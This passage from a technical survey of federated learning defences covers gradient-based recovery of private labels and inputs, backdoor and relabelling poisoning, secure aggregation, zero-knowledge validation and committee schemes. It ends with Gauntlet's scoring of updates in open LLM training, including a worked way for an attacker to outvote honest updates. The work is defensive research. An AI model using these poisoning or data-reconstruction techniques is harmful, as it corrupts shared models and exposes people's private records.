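For example, a hospital can protect a diagnosis by sometimes publishing a wrong one. With *k* possible labels, it publishes the true label with probability *e*^ε/(*e*^ε + *k* − 1) and otherwise publishes one of the others at random. The table shows the effect with ten labels, for an update that corrects 3% of answers and turns another 1% from right to wrong.

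| ε | Labels still correct | Measured gain in accuracy | Examples needed for equally clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 2.0 points | 1× |
| 5 | 94% | 1.9 points | 1.1× |
| 3 | 69% | 1.3 points | 1.7× |
| 1 | 23% | 0.3 points | 15× |

An ε of 3 looks acceptable for the label, which is all this calculation covers. Protecting the scan in the same way takes far more noise because it has thousands of pixels, and the noisy scan may not resemble any input the model will receive.

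Noise also makes tampering harder to spot. At ε = 3, 31 percent of an honest hospital's labels are wrong, so a doctor checking them by hand can't easily tell that hospital from one corrupting labels on purpose.

### Reading private data from an update

An update can reveal the data used to compute it, even though the data never leave the participant. The simplest case is a classifier that trains on a single example. Its last layer converts a list of numbers *h*, computed from the input, into a score for each class. Each class has its own weights and a bias, a constant added to the score.

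Suppose the example is a brain scan with the correct label "stroke", and the model gives "healthy" a probability of 0.7, "stroke" 0.2 and "tumour" 0.1. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the biases is these probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class, or (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Only the correct class has a negative entry, so anyone who sees the gradient can tell the diagnosis.

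The gradient for a class's weights is its bias gradient multiplied by *h*, the layer's input. If *h* is (5, 3) and the bias gradient for "stroke" is −0.8, the weight gradient is (−4, −2.4), and dividing it by −0.8 recovers (5, 3). In a model with only one layer, *h* is the private input itself.

With several examples, these signals mix, and in a deeper network *h* is only a summary of the input. An attacker can then use gradient matching, which starts with made-up images, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the real one. *Federated Art Chase* traces this method to a 2019 attack called Deep Leakage from Gradients. It also cites later work that reconstructed full-size photographs, and a 2021 finding that these results depend heavily on favourable assumptions, such as small batches and known labels.

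The October 2026 study tried these attacks on a model that recognises ten kinds of sketch. Participants trained only the last layer, which has 12,810 of the model's roughly 971,000 parameters. In the first attack, one participant took a single training step on five sketches, each from a different class.

The server found four of the five labels by picking the five most negative bias entries. It missed "line" because the model gave such a high probability of "line" to another sketch, a triangle, that the entry for "line" came out slightly positive. The server recovered all five labels when it also considered how strongly each class's weights had changed. This worked only within a narrow range of settings for combining the two signals, and a real attacker would have to guess the right setting.

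The reconstructed images were poor. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they averaged 0.130 against the originals and 0.055 against sketches of other classes. Pixel by pixel, they were further from the originals than a blank canvas. They showed a typical triangle or star instead of the one the participant had drawn. Giving the attacker the correct labels didn't improve them. The poor image quality is less reassuring for hospitals, where the label may be the most sensitive part of the record. Updates to a whole model also leak considerably more than updates to its last layer.

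In the second attack, the server used only the combined update from several participants to estimate how many sketches of each class they had. The last column shows the result of assuming all ten classes were equally common.

| Participants | Private sketches | Labels accounted for | Equal guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 12 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 28 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 56 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

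With five or more participants, the attack was less accurate than the equal guess. But combining updates didn't hide everything, because with two or more participants the server never counted a sketch from either of the two classes that nobody had. A better attack might recover more, since this one relied on gradients from typical sketches, while the private sketches were hard for the model.

### A defence that leaves the leak open

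*Federated Art Chase* then tested poisoning on the same model, with ten participants and 50 rounds. The malicious participants either planted a backdoor or relabelled circles as donuts. The table shows how often each attack produced the intended answer, first with plain averaging and then with FLTrust and the provider's 1,000 retained images.

| Attack | Malicious participants | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
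|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 30% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| Backdoor | 50% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| Backdoor | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| Relabelled circles | 30% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Relabelled circles | 50% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Relabelled circles | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Relabelling had no effect when 50 percent of participants were malicious because those five happened to hold only 21 percent of the circles. The three malicious participants in the 30 percent run held 64 percent of them.

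FLTrust stopped most of the poisoning unless every participant was malicious. When half or fewer were, it did not measurably reduce ordinary accuracy, and it added about 6 percent to the running time. With half the participants malicious, however, the backdoor's success rate was still rising at the end, from 3.0 to 4.0 percent over the last ten rounds. Each setting had only one run, and the reference images came from the same source as the test images, which favours FLTrust.

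The study provides no evidence that FLTrust reduced the leakage. The privacy attacks weren't repeated with FLTrust running, and there is little reason to expect a difference, because FLTrust scores and rescales updates only after the server has received them in full. A curious server can therefore analyse the same updates that it scores. The leakage figures don't apply directly to the poisoning runs, because the privacy attacks assumed one plain training step, while participants in the poisoning runs made a full pass through their data with Adam, an optimiser whose updates aren't simply scaled gradients.

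### Secure aggregation hides what the validator needs

Secure aggregation prevents this leak by letting the server see only the sum of the updates. One common method uses random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose participants A, B and C have the updates 4, 7 and −2. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 31.

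| Participant | Update | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50 + 20 | 74 |
| B | 7 | −50 + 31 | −12 |
| C | −2 | −20 − 31 | −53 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The server gets the correct sum, 9, without learning any of the three updates. Real systems draw the masks from a large range and use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so the server can learn nothing about an update from its masked value alone.

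Suppose C sends a poisoned update of −200. The server receives −251 from C, and the sum is −189. The sum is visibly wrong, but −251 looks no more suspicious than 74 or −12. A backdoor might not make the sum look unusual at all.

The server also can't test the model with and without C's update. It would need the sum of A's and B's updates, which is 11, and subtracting that from the total of 9 would reveal C's update. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) lists Krum, Zeno and this leave-one-out test among the methods that secure aggregation rules out.

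Participants can instead send separate updates with noise added, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for BDFL. Differential privacy limits what auditors can learn about the training data but does not reduce it to zero, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that auditors will learn nothing is too strong. Enough noise to hide a participant's data would also make the update's test score less reliable.

### Testing groups of updates

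FedGT, an earlier method that Xhemrishi and colleagues extend, is a compromise. The server puts participants into overlapping groups, each group uses secure aggregation, and the server tests the group sums on a test dataset. In their illustration with five participants, group 1 contains participants 1, 3 and 4, group 2 contains 2, 4 and 5, and group 3 contains 1, 4 and 5. If a group fails whenever it has a malicious member, a single attacker produces one of these patterns:

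| Malicious participant | Groups that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 |

Every pattern is different, so the server can identify a lone attacker from three tests. With two attackers, the results can be ambiguous. If participants 1 and 2 are both malicious, all three groups fail, just as they do when only participant 4 is malicious.

With these groups, the server must not also learn the sum of all five updates. Groups 1 and 2 together contain participant 4 twice and everyone else once, so the server could add their sums and subtract the total to get participant 4's update. FedGT chooses its groups so that no combination of the tested sums in one round reveals a single participant's model. Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken when the groups change between rounds. Late in training, each participant's model barely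 changes, so the server could combine sums from different rounds.

The experiments tested several versions with 15 participants, one to seven of whom were malicious. The best version under secure aggregation compares groups' results within each round and between rounds. Its F1 score for detecting attackers was at least 0.97 on CIFAR-10 with IID data. The score fell to 0.72–0.88 with non-IID data and was 0.80–0.91 on photographs of skin lesions.

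### EIFFeL: proving that a hidden update passes

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, use such proofs to test each update separately while keeping it hidden. A round works as follows:

1. The server publishes a test made of additions and multiplications. It takes the test's settings, such as a maximum length or a reference gradient, from a clean public dataset.
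2. Each participant splits its update into shares, along with a proof that the update passes, and sends one encrypted share to every other participant.
3. The server announces a random number. Participants use it to compute a short summary of each proof from their shares, and the server combines the summaries to learn which updates passed.
4. Participants add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs the total.

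The shares are points on a curve that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number. With straight lines, the three updates from the masking example could look like this:

| Update | Line | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 | 4 + 3*x* | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| B: 7 | 7 − 2*x* | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| C: −2 | −2 + 5*x* | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Sum: 9 | 9 + 6*x* | 15 | 21 | 27 |

One share reveals nothing, because a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere, but two shares determine the line. EIFFeL uses more complicated curves, so the malicious participants learn nothing even if they all combine their shares.

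Unlike masks, shares still work if the server rejects an update. Without C's shares, the remaining shares add up to 12, 13 and 14, which lie on the line 11 + *x*, so the total is 11. In the masking example, dropping C's number would give 62, because the masks would no longer cancel.

The proof also encodes numbers as curves. Suppose the test limits an update's length and the update is (3, 4). Computing its squared length requires two multiplications, 3 × 3 = 9 and 4 × 4 = 16. The participant encodes 3 and 4 as *f*(*x*) = *x* + 2, which equals 3 at *x* = 1 and 4 at *x* = 2. It encodes the products as *h*(*x*) = (*x* + 2)², which equals 9 and 16 at the same points. A dishonest participant might make the update look shorter by using an *h* that equals 9 and 10 there.

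To catch this, the participants and the server check whether *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)² at the random number from step 3. A false *h* of the same degree can match at no more than two points, and the number comes from a range of about 2⁵⁶ values. They do the calculation on shares, so nobody sees the 3 or the 4. In Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' larger tests, a false proof had about a one in a trillion chance of passing.

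### Tests, costs and limits

EIFFeL supports tests that look at one update at a time, which excludes Krum. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried four:

- a limit on the update's length
- a limit on its distance from a gradient computed on the public dataset
- Zeno++
- the cosine between the update and the previous round's combined update

Loss-based scores are possible in principle but would take far more computation. The reported figures assume about four multiplications per parameter in the update, whereas running even a simple network on 100 reference examples takes about 100 multiplications per parameter.

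To save time, EIFFeL also compresses the updates with a random projection. The projection roughly preserves the updates' lengths and the angles between them, but nobody can run a compressed update as a model. The table gives the overhead per round with 100 participants, 10 of them malicious.

| Dataset | Numbers per compressed update | Time | Data per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 2.4 s | 13.3 MB |
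| Fashion-MNIST | 5,000 | 10.7 s | 65.8 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 20.5 s | 132 MB |

On CIFAR-10, compression lowered accuracy by about 7 percent. The model has 273,000 parameters, and the time and data needed grow in proportion to the size of the update, so a round without compression would take about nine minutes and 3.6 GB per participant. Rounds also take longer with more participants. With 1,000 numbers per update, the time rises from 2.4 seconds for 100 participants to 10.4 seconds for 250.

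The public dataset in these experiments had 10,000 images, a hundred times as many as FLTrust usually needed. A group that can't find that much public data would have to show that a smaller set gives good enough settings.

EIFFeL also requires that fewer than a third of participants be malicious, because participants check one another's proofs. FLTrust can sometimes withstand a malicious majority, so hiding updates this way loses one of the main advantages of trusted reference data.

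### Proofs that one checker can verify

Other systems use zk-SNARKs, short proofs that a single checker can verify, so these systems don't need most of the checkers to be honest. Producing zk-SNARKs takes much more computation than producing EIFFeL's type of proof, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say performs about three orders of magnitude better.

In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), each participant publishes a commitment to its model and proves how many examples in a public dataset the model classifies correctly. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), each participant instead proves its model's cosine similarity to a benchmark model, a measure that is easy to express as additions and multiplications.

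Both systems reveal the score, while EIFFeL reveals only whether an update passed. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) warns that a series of scores on a public dataset can leak information. As participants keep adjusting their models to do well on that dataset, changes in loss or accuracy may help an attacker work out what is in their training data.

*ZK-HybridFL* keeps the test examples private as well. A participant proves that the published predictions and loss came from the model and test data it committed to. But if participants choose their own test examples, an attacker can pick ones that a poisoned model handles well.

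### Proving that the server followed the rules

EIFFeL hides updates from the server but trusts it to apply the test honestly. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, from September 2026, the server instead sees every update in full and must prove to participants and outside auditors that it followed the rules. The system therefore offers no protection against a server that tries to reconstruct training data.

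Each participant scales its update to length 1, publishes a commitment to every number in it, and gives the server the values needed to open the commitments. The server adds up the scaled updates and computes each one's cosine with the sum. It rejects updates whose cosine is below a fixed threshold and averages the rest at their original lengths. It then publishes proofs that the cosines, the accept-or-reject decisions, and the average are correct.

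The system supports this cosine test and some variations, such as using the average cosine as the threshold. Krum and the median would take much more computation to prove, because they require pairwise distances or sorting. The table gives estimated times for one round.

| Parameters | Participants | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
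| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 min | 14 min |

These times come from counting operations, not from full runs. At the scales tested, the proofs were hundreds of megabytes in size. If the server might collude with a participant to accept a wrongly scaled update, every participant has to supply another proof, which adds 28 minutes to verification in the largest case.

Hospitals that train a model over several months could probably accept these delays, but a phone network with rounds every few minutes couldn't. When 10 to 40 percent of participants were malicious, the method's accuracy averaged 2.7 points below that of plain averaging without an attack. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum lost 4.1, so the method's main benefit over the median is that outsiders can check the result.

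The system compares updates with their own sum rather than using a reference dataset, so it needs an honest majority. A shared reference dataset could remove that requirement and simplify the proof. Anyone can add the commitments together or multiply them by known numbers. If everyone knows the reference update *g*₀, an auditor can therefore multiply a participant's commitments by the matching entries of *g*₀ and add the results. This gives a commitment to the inner product without any proof from the server. The server would still have to prove its accept-or-reject decisions and the final average, and it would still see every update.

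## Validation without a common dataset

Abed and colleagues argue that a common test dataset defeats the purpose of federated learning, because participants have to release labelled records to build it. This objection is strong when the only suitable examples are private, but a public dataset that fits the task largely avoids it. Groups without such a dataset can test updates on each validator's private data or on synthetic data, or they can compare the updates with one another, which requires no data.

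### Committees that test on private data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, replace the server with a committee of participants. In their system, BFLC, each member measures the accuracy of every update on its own data, and the update's score is the median. The committee records the good updates on a blockchain and averages them. The participants with the best scores form the next committee. Members don't train while they serve, so none serves twice in a row and the test data change every round.

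Li and colleagues argue that if most of the first committee is honest, no malicious participant can join a later one, because only a malicious majority would accept its updates. This argument doesn't cover attackers who train honestly until they have enough seats. Li and colleagues consider that case separately and conclude that the attack works only if attackers make up more than half of all participants. But their calculation assumes 1,000 participants, and small committees are less safe. One of their experiments used a committee of 18. If 40 percent of participants are malicious and seats are in effect random, attackers win a majority on a committee that size about 13 percent of the time, and have about an even chance of winning one at least once in five rounds. Once they have a majority, they can keep voting for one another.

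BFLC reached 89.3 to 90.0 percent accuracy on handwritten characters from 900 simulated devices without an attack, at most 0.7 points below plain averaging. It withstood a larger share of malicious participants than the median did, even when malicious committee members gave one another's updates scores of 90 to 100 percent. However, the attackers only added random noise to their updates, which is fairly easy to detect.

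*Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (2021) introduced VBFL, which has workers that train, validators that vote and miners that record the votes. With 15 percent of devices malicious, its model reached 87 percent accuracy, 7.4 times that of undefended training. According to Abed and colleagues, each VBFL validator uses its own data to retrain the model it receives, then votes based on the change in accuracy. LBFL, a lighter system, also retrains the model but uses less data. Its contribution score also counts the number of examples and training passes that a worker reports, and a worker can misreport both.

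Retraining can hide an attack. When Abed and colleagues tested VBFL on IID data, it detected none of the updates with added noise, because one pass of retraining on representative data repaired them.

Both systems also reject many honest updates. With IID data and no attackers, VBFL excluded 40 percent of them and LBFL 50 percent. With non-IID data, a validator compares each update with a model trained on the validator's own mix of classes, so an honest update from a participant with a different mix tends to score poorly. At their published settings, both systems then rejected nearly all updates and training stalled. Even at the most permissive settings that still allowed training, VBFL excluded 10 percent of honest updates and LBFL 81 percent.

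A false vote is hard to tell from an honest disagreement. A children's hospital may vote against an update because it works badly for children, and a rival may vote against it to damage the sender, but the two votes look identical on the blockchain.

### FLShield: testing mixtures of updates

Committee members also see other participants' updates, from which they might reconstruct private data. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by having the server mix updates before validators see them. One version groups similar updates and averages each group. The other builds a separate mixture for each update, with 25 percent from that update and 75 percent from others that point in a similar direction.

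Validators report how much each mixture lowers the loss on each class separately, which makes honest validators agree more closely. Suppose a mixture lowers the loss on cats by 0.2 and raises it on dogs by 0.1. A validator whose images are 90 percent cats and 10 percent dogs would measure an average improvement of 0.17, while one with the opposite proportions would measure a decline of 0.07. If they report each class separately, both give the same two numbers.

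The server discards reports that differ too much from the others and averages the rest. It ranks the mixtures by how well each does on its worst class and keeps the top half. It then limits the length of the original updates that went into those mixtures and averages them.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for two attacks, with 40 percent of participants malicious. In one attack the malicious participants relabelled cars as trucks, and in the other they planted a backdoor.

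| Defence | Cars recognised | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| FLTrust | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| FLShield, grouped | 81.1% | 1.7% |
| FLShield, one mixture per update | 83.6% | 1.7% |
| Perfect removal of malicious updates | 83.6% | 2.8% |

FLShield detected the backdoor even though the validators had no triggered images. Malicious participants replaced some of their clean training examples with triggered ones, so their updates improved ordinary accuracy less than honest updates did. When they used very few triggered examples, their updates ranked in the top half, but the backdoor failed even without a defence. An attacker who could plant a backdoor with fewer examples might get past this test.

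Kabir and colleagues also tried to reconstruct training images from the mixtures and got nothing recognisable. The server still sees every update, but they outline a cryptographic version that would prevent this. The method works only for classification and relies on most validators being honest. When malicious validators sent false reports and the server didn't filter them, the model recognised only 15.7 percent of cars.

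### SLVR: testing on hidden examples

Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, use secure multi-party computation to hide both the updates and the test examples. SafeNet's owners also contribute secret examples, but SafeNet pools them, while SLVR scores an update separately on each participant's sample. If at most *f* participants are malicious, a round works as follows:

1. Each participant splits its update and a random sample of its training data into secret shares and sends them to a few computing servers.
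2. For each update, the servers choose 2*f* + 1 participants at random. They calculate how much the update changes the model's accuracy on each one's sample.
3. They sort these changes, drop *f*/2 from each end and average the remaining *f* + 1.
4. They drop the *f* updates with the lowest averages, along with any update much longer than the median length.
5. They add up the other updates and reveal only the total.

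With 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, the servers test each update on 21 samples, drop the five highest and five lowest results, and keep at most 90 updates.

Malicious participants can submit false examples as well as bad updates. Choosing 2*f* + 1 samples guarantees that most are honest, but the dishonest ones can still distort a trimmed average. Suppose all ten attackers land on the committee for an honest update and force the lowest possible result, −1, while the 11 honest samples each show a gain of 0.01. After trimming, five results of −1 remain, and the average is −0.45, whereas the median would be 0.01. Random selection makes this case extremely unlikely. Even having more than five of the ten attackers on a given committee happens only about 0.5 percent of the time.

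Choi and colleagues tested SLVR against an attack adapted to each defence, with 10 percent of participants malicious. They let the attackers directly set the results on their own samples, which gave the attackers more power than any false examples could. The other three defences took their settings from 10,000 public images. The table shows accuracy in percent after 500 rounds. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

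| Dataset | Limit on length | Distance from a reference update | Cosine threshold | SLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45.4 | 96.5 | 86.3 | 97.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 58.3 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 83.0 |
| SVHN | 18.9 | 30.8 | 43.1 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.2 | 29.1 | 22.1 | 73.3 |

SLVR did far better than the other defences on the harder datasets, but this doesn't show that private examples are better than public ones, because SLVR measures accuracy and the other defences use only an update's length or direction. An accuracy test on the 10,000 public images might have done just as well.

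Private examples have a clearer advantage when the participants' data change. Choi and colleagues began with 100 participants with MNIST data. At regular intervals, either 20 of them switched to SVHN or 20 new participants with SVHN data joined. The defences that used a fixed MNIST dataset to set a limit on the length or distance of updates rejected every SVHN update, because those updates were much longer. SLVR's test data changed with the participants' data, and the model trained with it kept improving on both datasets.

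However, SLVR's length limit was turned off for this experiment. A competing defence with a limit based on the median length also struggled, so SLVR might have had the same problem with its limit on. The version that adapted to new data therefore lacked the limit used in the version that had withstood the attacks. The experiment also didn't allow anyone to renew the public dataset, which a real group could do.

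SLVR takes a lot of computation. The table gives the time for the accuracy check, with three computing servers and only ten examples per sample.

| Model | Participants | Local network | Simulated internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 parameters | 10 | 13 s | 110 s |
| 60,000 parameters | 20 | 20 s | 175 s |
| 11 million parameters | 10 | 4.4 min | 35 min |
| 11 million parameters | 20 | 7.2 min | 58 min |

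These figures probably cover only one update, because doubling the number of participants raises the number of samples per update from three to five, and the times rise by about the same ratio. If so, checking 20 updates to the larger model one after another over the internet would take about 19 hours per round. The servers could run many of the checks in parallel, as Choi and colleagues point out. For the larger model with 20 participants, the length check adds 14 minutes over the internet and 9.6 GB of data.

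The servers never reveal the scores, so participants can't check them and have to trust that most of the servers are honest. The timed version also assumes that even dishonest servers follow the protocol and only try to learn secrets.

### Synthetic reference data

A generative model can produce test examples that aren't copies of anyone's records. *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) describes two earlier methods that do this. In GANDefense, the server trains a generative adversarial network, in which one model creates examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The server then rejects updates that score below a threshold on the generated examples. GANDefense may need some clean data to start with, but GAN-Filter doesn't, because the current shared model guides its generator.

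GAN-Filter's drawback is that a poisoned model corrupts its test. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on IID MNIST, GAN-Filter kept accuracy at about 94 percent when attackers reversed their updates, but accuracy fell below 10 percent when fake participants steadily pushed the model towards a bad one.

In FedFG, each participant splits its model into an extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, which turns the features into an answer. The participant keeps the extractor private and sends the server the classifier, along with a generator it has trained to produce features typical of each class.

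The generator uses flow matching, which trains it to move random noise step by step towards realistic data. Suppose the noise value is 2 and the real feature is 10. A quarter of the way along a straight path between them, the value is 4, and the generator learns to move it at a speed of 8 per unit of time. After training on many such paths, the generator can turn new noise into a new feature.

The server averages all the generators into one, which it uses to produce features for randomly chosen classes. It gives the same features to every classifier, then measures each one's accuracy and how far its predicted probabilities differ from the others'. It excludes any participant whose predictions are unusually different or whose accuracy is less than about half the average. It then averages the remaining classifiers and generators, giving more weight to accurate participants.

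The participants being validated therefore help create the validation data. The first average includes every participant's generator, even those from participants the server excluded in the previous round, although low accuracy reduces their weight. A participant that sends a generator with very large parameters could dominate this average, just as one large update can dominate plain averaging. An attacker could also train its generator to produce features of sevens for the label "one". If enough participants did this, honest classifiers would appear to misclassify the generated features.

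The generated features still let FedFG's server test every classifier on the same inputs and compare their outputs instead of their parameters, which can differ for harmless reasons. No participant has to release a real example. But the features don't provide the independent evidence that a trusted dataset would, so the method still depends on honest participants to outweigh the others. A backdoor will probably pass too, because honest participants' generators are unlikely to produce features of triggered images.

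The experiments used ten participants, one to three of them malicious, and attacks began after 20 rounds of honest training. With non-IID data, FedFG reached 90 to 92 percent accuracy on MNIST and 48 to 53 percent on CIFAR-10 under three attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, it lost little accuracy even when half the participants were malicious, although they too had trained honestly for the first 20 rounds.

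When attacks began in the first round, FedFG failed in one case, when three of ten participants reversed their updates on non-IID MNIST. The attackers altered both their classifiers and their generators, but with general-purpose attacks not designed to corrupt the test. Wang and colleagues also prove that training converges, but they assume the server almost always identifies the honest participants correctly, which is the point in doubt.

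### PoCQ: no test data

PoCQ, Abed and colleagues' system, compares updates with one another, as Krum does, but divides the work among small committees and publishes evidence for each vote. Each participant first publishes a commitment to its update and the length of the change in each layer of the model. For their network, these lengths reduce about 1.66 million numbers to four. Each participant sends its update to four to six validators only after everyone has committed, so attackers can't adjust their updates after seeing honest ones from the same round. A formula assigns the validators using the hash of the previous block on the blockchain, so participants can't choose their own.

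A validator compares each update with the median of the other updates it holds, including its own. It divides the length of each layer's change by the median length for that layer, and rejects the update if two or more of these ratios are above 2.5 or below 0.1. It also rejects the update if its cosine with the median update is below −0.1. Suppose the median lengths are 2, 3, 10 and 1:

| Update | Lengths | Ratios | Cosine | Result |
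|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, unusual data | 2.4, 2.7, 9, 3 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.9, 3 | 0.2 | Accept |
| Added noise | 7, 9, 60, 1.5 | 3.5, 3, 6, 1.5 | 0.1 | Reject |
| Reversed direction | 2, 3, 10, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.3 | Reject |

The first update passes because only one ratio is out of range. The third update is reversed, which doesn't change its length, so it can be detected only by its cosine.

Validators publish the ratios and the cosine with their votes. The lengths and assignments are public, so anyone can recompute the ratios. The cosine is harder to check because it depends on the updates. A rejected participant can challenge the vote, and the validator must then disclose the updates it used. The earlier commitments prevent the validator from substituting different ones.

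This procedure has two weaknesses. A challenge exposes the updates of other participants, who may have had nothing to do with the dispute. Only a rejected participant can challenge a vote, so if a validator reports a false cosine to help an accomplice pass, nobody can force it to show its evidence.

### PoCQ's results

Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ on images of colon tissue with 20 participants, four of them malicious. The table shows the share of malicious updates that each system excluded with non-IID data. Fang, LIE and Min-Max are attacks that craft updates to look normal. In this test, the attackers could see every honest update, which PoCQ wouldn't normally allow.

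| Attack | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 93% | 51% | 92% |
| Reversed direction | 91% | 69% | 92% |
| Min-Max | 5% | 25% | 96% |
| Fang | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| LIE | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| *Honest updates excluded, on average* | *1%* | *8%* | *77%* |

PoCQ's main advantage is that it rarely excludes honest updates. Its precision, the share of excluded updates that were malicious, averaged 0.58 across the attacks, compared with 0.39 for VBFL. With IID data it was 0.88, compared with 0.29 for LBFL. Across the five non-IID runs, PoCQ suspended 8 of 20 attackers and 4 of 80 honest participants, while VBFL excluded 12 attackers and 25 honest participants.

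Despite its high precision, PoCQ missed nearly all the carefully crafted updates. LIE updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the median update, compared with 0.23 for honest updates, so they looked more normal than the honest ones. They did little damage with four attackers. Across the five attacks with non-IID data, model accuracy averaged 76.7 percent with PoCQ, 76.0 with VBFL, 71.0 with LBFL and 74.4 with undefended averaging.

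PoCQ's validation took 125 milliseconds per validator per round, about half of LBFL's 253 and 92 percent less than VBFL's 1,530. But PoCQ checks more digital signatures. With signature checks included, it took 296 milliseconds, only 4 percent less than LBFL's 308.

Published evidence worked well against crude dishonest voting. When three, six or nine of the 20 validators voted against everyone, PoCQ removed all of them and no honest participants. It also caught participants that copied someone else's update exactly, but missed all four that changed their copies slightly.

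PoCQ fails once attackers make up half the participants. Accuracy was 77.6 percent when eight of 20 participants sent reversed updates. With ten, accuracy fell to 13.2 percent and PoCQ excluded 96 percent of honest updates. Abed and colleagues acknowledge that going beyond this limit would require an outside reference such as FLTrust's dataset.

The PoCQ experiments didn't include FLTrust or T-BFL, because supplying a dataset would have changed the problem PoCQ was designed to solve. That is a fair choice for hospitals that can't share any records, but the experiments don't show whether a group with a usable shared dataset would do better with PoCQ than with either of those methods.

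### What each option needs and reveals

| Option | What it needs | Whether others can check it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFLC, VBFL and LBFL | Labelled data at each validator and mostly honest validators | No, because the test data are private | Each update, to its validators at least |
| FLShield | Labelled data at each validator, mostly honest validators and an honest server | No | Mixed updates to validators and every update to the server |
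| SLVR | Secret-shared examples, a limit on the number of attackers and mostly honest computing servers | No, because the scores stay hidden | Only the combined update |
| FedFG | A generator from each participant and enough honest ones to keep the test sound | Only if the server publishes the classifiers, the generator and its random choices | Each classifier and generator, to the server |
| PoCQ | An honest majority, but no test data | Anyone can check the lengths; checking a cosine takes a challenge from a rejected participant | Layer lengths to everyone, each update to its validators, and more updates after a challenge |

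## Open training of language models on a public corpus

All of these alternatives exist because participants may have no suitable data that they can share. Open training of language models mostly avoids this problem because participants train on text from the public web. Every participant and validator can hold the same corpus, and any random part of it can serve as a reference dataset. Sharing that part reveals almost nothing private, and if an update leaks its training data, the leaked text was already public.

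A public corpus also makes scoring fairer. The organiser can give each participant a random part of it, which makes the participants' data close to IID, so no participant is in the specialist hospital's position.

Open entry creates a different problem, because anyone can join without approval or identification. These systems also pay participants, so some will try to get paid for work they haven't done.

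### How Gauntlet scores an update

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, which runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in tokens. Bittensor consists of "subnets", each with its own task and scoring rules. In each round, a Gauntlet validator picks a few participants at random and gives each one's update Δ the score

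*L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ − βΔ, *D*)

where θ is the current model, *L* the loss, *D* a small random sample of the training corpus and β the size of the test step. This is Zeno's score without the penalty on length.

The test step β is smaller than the learning rate α, the step the model takes in training, because a single update is noisier than a combination of many. Lidin and colleagues found that large test steps often gave negative scores and inconsistent rankings. Curvature helps explain this. For a small step, the fall in loss is roughly proportional to β and the overshoot to β², so halving the step halves the fall but cuts the overshoot to a quarter.

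When testing an update, the validator uses only the sign of each entry, so an entry of 0.002 and an entry of 500 move their parameters by the same amount. Multiplying an update by 1,000 changes none of its signs, so its score stays the same. Lidin and colleagues expect badly scaled updates to score poorly, but this can't be true of an update whose entries are all too large by the same factor.

Gauntlet deals with long updates by dividing each one by its length before adding them up. It then takes the sign of each parameter's total, so every parameter moves up or down by α. Lidin and colleagues report that this scaling greatly reduced the influence of faulty and malicious participants, and that it didn't slow training in a simulation where everyone cooperated.

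Updates of equal length can still have unequal influence on particular parameters. Suppose 14 honest updates are identical and spread their length evenly over all *d* parameters, so that each entry is 1/√*d*. An attacker who concentrates an update on *m* parameters has entries of 1/√*m* there, and outvotes the other 14 if *m* is less than *d*/196. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, that is about 6 million, ignoring the compression that Gauntlet applies to updates. The attacker can still move each of these parameters by only α per round.

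### Ratings and quick checks

Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a participant that never changes its method, and the validator can't test everyone each time. Within a single round, however, participants that had processed more data tended to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore uses the rankings to update a lasting rating for each participant with OpenSkill, a system designed for multiplayer games that can compare players who have never played each other.

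Lidin and colleagues simulated three participants. One trained on the usual 400,000 tokens per round, another trained on 800,000, and the third fell three rounds behind. Their loss scores fluctuated, but their ratings soon separated.

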